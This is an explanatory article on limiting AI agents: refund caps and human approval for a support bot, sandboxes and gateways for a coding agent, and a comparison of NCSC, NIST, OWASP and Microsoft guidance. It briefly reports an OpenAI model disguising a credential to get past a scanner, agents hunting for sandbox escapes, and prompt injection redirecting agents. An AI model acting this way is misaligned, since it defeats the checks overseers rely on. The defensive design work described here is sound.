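Customers have a reason to mislead an agent that can issue refunds. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, describes a support bot that was meant only to look up orders but could also issue refunds, because its token gave it more access than the task needed. An agent whose job includes refunds needs that access, so the organisation has to limit what the agent can do with each refund.

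It can start with the refund tool itself. If the tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and always pays the card used for that order, the agent can't send money to an account named in an injected message. The remaining rules need several mechanisms:

| Rule | Control |
|---|---|
| A refund can't exceed the order's price or $50 | A fixed check in the payment system |
| The customer must have passed an identity check earlier in the conversation | A history-aware monitor |
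| The agent's refunds can't exceed $2,000 a day in total | A running total in the payment system |
| A larger refund needs approval for that exact order and amount | A paused call and a human reviewer |
| Replies contain no card numbers | A content filter |
| The customer's explanation is plausible | Instructions in the prompt |

The daily limit matters because the limit on single refunds doesn't restrict how many refunds the agent can issue. A thousand fraudulent requests for $50 each could otherwise cost $50,000. The daily limit caps losses at $2,000 a day unless a human approves more, even if customers persuade the model every time. The payment system has to update the day's total in the same operation as each payment, or two conversations could both use the last of the allowance.

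The software also has to check permissions at every call. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a support system that approves access once, at start-up, then relies on the stored approval. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can use account functions that should need a fresh check, then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Separate credentials and network barriers between those agents would limit the damage.

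The same agencies recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in stages. At first, the refund agent could propose refunds for staff to issue. The organisation would learn how often staff disagree with the agent and which legitimate refunds the rules block. It could then let the agent issue small refunds itself.

### A coding agent with a shell and network access

An agent with a shell can run almost any command, so a list of permitted tools does little to restrict it. If a tool is missing, the agent can write a program that does the same thing. The main limits therefore have to come from the operating system, the network and the agent's credentials.

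The organisation can run each task in a new sandbox that contains only the project and test data, and destroy the sandbox when the task ends. Destroying the sandbox also removes any program the agent left to run later. A gateway can refuse all connections except downloads from a short list of software sources. The agent's credential can cover one repository and expire within hours, with no keys for live systems in the sandbox.

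These limits also make some history-dependent rules unnecessary. An agent that can't reach customer data needs no rule about what it may send after reading it. But the source code may also be confidential, so the gateway still has to restrict uploads.

The agent will sometimes need to act outside the sandbox, for example to publish its changes. A second model can review routine requests, and a person can approve changes to the live product. A scanner can check outgoing code for passwords in known formats, but OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential to get past such a scanner, so keeping live credentials out of the sandbox is a stronger protection. Prompting still helps keep the agent on task.

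A sandbox usually fails because of a weakness in its software or settings, whereas a reviewer may misjudge what the user has authorised, so their errors are probably less correlated than those of two reviewing models. But an agent that keeps looking for a way out may eventually find one that avoids both. The organisation therefore also needs to watch for repeated attempts and be able to cut off the agent's network access immediately.

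For a small project with no secrets, a good backup and no connection to live systems, the sandbox alone may be enough.

### Where official and industry guidance agrees

Official bodies broadly agree that organisations should use controls outside the model to limit agents. In interim advice published in August 2026, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It recommends network connections that are closed by default, short-lived credentials and a way to halt the agent at once. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* lists careful prompting among the NCSC's other measures.

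The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for agent identity in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST considers guardrails insufficient on their own and wants software to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. NIST recommends combining delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions to counter confused-deputy attacks. It accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

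More detailed NIST controls for agents are still in preparation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among its proposed subjects, but in late October the draft outline it offered covered only predictive AI. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI, under an executive order of September 2026.)

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, names goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse among its ten risks for agents (OWASP, 2025). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes goal hijack as redirecting an agent through injected instructions or poisoned content. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises OWASP's principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least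 privilege, because an agent with few permissions can still have too much freedom in how it uses them.

### Where the guidance disagrees

Guidance differs most on which tasks agents should do at all. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies, including the NCSC, advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading excludes many agents that issue refunds or work on confidential code. The NCSC's August advice is more flexible. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC advised organisations to add safeguards when the consequences of failure exceed what they can tolerate. NIST also lets organisations apply its principles according to risk.

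Professional Security reports that the NCSC advises using a sandbox for every agent, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that it recommends one for higher-risk deployments. A full sandbox would add little for a search assistant with one read-only tool.

Official documents also address different threats. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, mainly covers the training and evaluation of highly capable agents, though it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. It defines a control incident as an agent breaking its limits without direction from its operator or an attacker. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, whereas injected instructions are central to the threat OWASP calls goal hijack. An organisation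 with a coding agent has to plan both for prompt injection and for the agent breaking its limits undirected. *Key Practices* also advises designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

NIST wants deterministic access decisions, while the six agencies also recommend a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy. The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a person as well for high-stakes ones. Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they share a model and read the same text, because they will probably make the same errors. It would be stronger evidence if they used different models and different information.

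Microsoft's Agent Control Specification can combine a classifier or language model with a fixed policy. The classifier or model supplies evidence, and the policy decides whether to allow the action, warn, deny it or escalate it. The policy's decision is deterministic, but it can still be wrong if the evidence is wrong. If a check fails to run, the default is to block the action.

Under the specification, a check can take account of earlier calls or approvals only if the organisation's own software includes them in the snapshot it supplies to the check. In Microsoft's worked example, the snapshot contains only the pending email call. That is enough to stop email to outsiders, but this setup would give the same verdict in the office agent's runs A, B and C.

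(OWASP has a different document with the same initials, OWASP's *Agent Control Standard*, which also covers how agent software lets outside policies intervene. Its donation to the group featured among the announcements by OWASP (2026) in September, so a product that claims to support "ACS" may mean either one.)
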